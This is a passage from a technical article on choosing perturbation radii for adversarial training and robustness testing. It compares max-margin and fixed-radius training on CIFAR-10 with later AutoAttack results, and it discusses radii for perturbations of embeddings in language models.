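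At radius 2, the smallest lead is −1, so the rival is ahead by 1. Suppose a training step changes the lead so that it falls as 1 − 2δ until it reaches −0.5, then stays there as δ grows. The smallest lead has risen from −1 to −0.5, so the model is less confident in its worst error, but the minimum distance has fallen from 1 to 0.5, so the nearest error is closer.

Ding and colleagues' method, max-margin adversarial (MMA) training, is designed to keep each image's radius equal to its minimum distance. For each correctly classified image, the method estimates the distance to the nearest error, trains the model on the altered image at that distance, and stores the estimate as the starting radius for the next search. Once the distance exceeds a chosen maximum, the method no longer aims to enlarge it. The model trains on misclassified images without alteration.

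In the early CIFAR-10 experiment from the second section, training at a fixed l2 radius of 2.5 left nearly twice as many images with distances below 0.05 as MMA training did, which supports the theory. Fixed-radius training also pushed some distances above 2.5, so it mostly enlarged distances that were already large. However, the usual test radius is 0.5, and the problem may be smaller when training at that radius.

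The fuller comparison used l∞ attacks on CIFAR-10. A gradual version of fixed-radius training increased the radius from zero over the first 50 passes through the data:

| Training | Unaltered images | Radius 8/255 | Radius 16/255 | Radius 24/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, 8/255 | 85.1% | 46.5% | 12.3% | 1.6% |
| Fixed, 16/255 | 68.9% | 46.1% | 22.7% | 7.0% |
| Fixed, 24/255 | 10.9% | 10.3% | 10.0% | 9.7% |
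| Gradual, up to 24/255 | 58.4% | 41.1% | 23.8% | 9.7% |
| MMA, maximum 32/255 | 84.4% | 47.2% | 18.9% | 4.8% |

Doubling the fixed radius from 8/255 to 16/255 lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 16 points and did not improve accuracy at 8/255, although it helped against larger attacks. Training at 24/255 from the start failed, but increasing the radius gradually to that value worked much better. This result fits the theory, since the radius starts below most images' minimum distances. MMA training kept most of the accuracy on unaltered images and did well across the smaller radii without a carefully chosen setting.

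Later tests weakened the case for MMA training. When Croce and Hein attacked the l∞ MMA model with AutoAttack, its robust accuracy at 8/255 fell from the reported 47.18% to 41.44%. The earlier fixed-radius model by Mądry and colleagues scored 44.04% under the same test. Auto-PGD with cross-entropy loss left the MMA model's accuracy at 50.12%, while the targeted version with the difference of logits ratio loss reduced it to 41.74%. Much of the model's apparent robustness therefore depended on the attack's loss.

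The l2 result held up better. At radius 0.5, the MMA model's accuracy under AutoAttack was 66.09%, close to the reported 66.18%. But this was the lowest of the five CIFAR-10 models in Croce and Hein's l2 comparison, the best of which scored 72.91%. The ranking shows that a separate radius for each image wasn't enough to produce the best model at the standard test radius, but it doesn't refute the theory, because the models differ in more than their training radius.

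Fixed training radii remain common. *SORA* uses one per dataset, and so does *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026), which uses an l∞ radius of 4/255 and checks its results at 8/255. Models trained at 8/255 were consistently slightly less accurate on unaltered test images, but the overall findings stayed the same.

Training can also teach a model the wrong label if the ball extends past h. In preliminary results, Bartoldson and colleagues found that training attacks also produce some invalid images. On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues found that models trained at larger radii agreed less often with people on digits whose labels had changed. Even models trained at l∞ radii below 0.1 did worse than an undefended model. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

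### Radii inside a model

An attack can also search an l2 ball around a model's internal vectors. A language model, for example, turns each word or word piece into a vector called an embedding, and later layers use these to compute further vectors called activations. An attack can perturb any of these vectors to test whether small internal changes alter the output, and a defence can train the model against such perturbations.

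Embeddings and activations, unlike pixel values, have no fixed range. Suppose a network first multiplies its embeddings by a weight matrix. If we make every embedding ten times longer and every weight in that matrix ten times smaller, the network gives the same answers, but each minimum distance in the embedding space is ten times larger. We therefore can't tell whether a radius of 0.5 is large or small without knowing how long the vectors usually are.

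Reznik and colleagues had to choose a radius for an image generator whose input includes a vector of 128 random numbers. They limited the vector's length to 11.5 because the generator was trained on vectors with a typical length of about 11.3. This ball is centred on zero and keeps the whole vector within the generator's training range. For a perturbation of an embedding, the corresponding choice is a fraction of the embedding's typical length, such as 5%. Unlike an absolute radius, this fraction stays the same when the network is rescaled.

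The distance to other words sets an upper limit on the radius. If the embeddings of "hot" and "cold" are 0.8 apart, a ball of radius 0.8 around "hot" contains "cold". Replacing "hot" with "cold" may change the correct answer to a question, in which case the model should be allowed to change its output. At smaller radii, most points in the ball correspond to no word, so nobody can read the altered input and decide what the right answer is, and the tester has to assume that the original answer still applies.

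A failure at a point that matches no real word's embedding shows that the model is sensitive to internal changes, but a user who can only type text may be unable to reach it. A proof that the ball contains no failures is more useful, because it also covers any real word whose embedding lies inside. Testing radii at several fractions of the typical embedding length would show how quickly failures appear as the ball grows, without treating any one radius as the natural choice.
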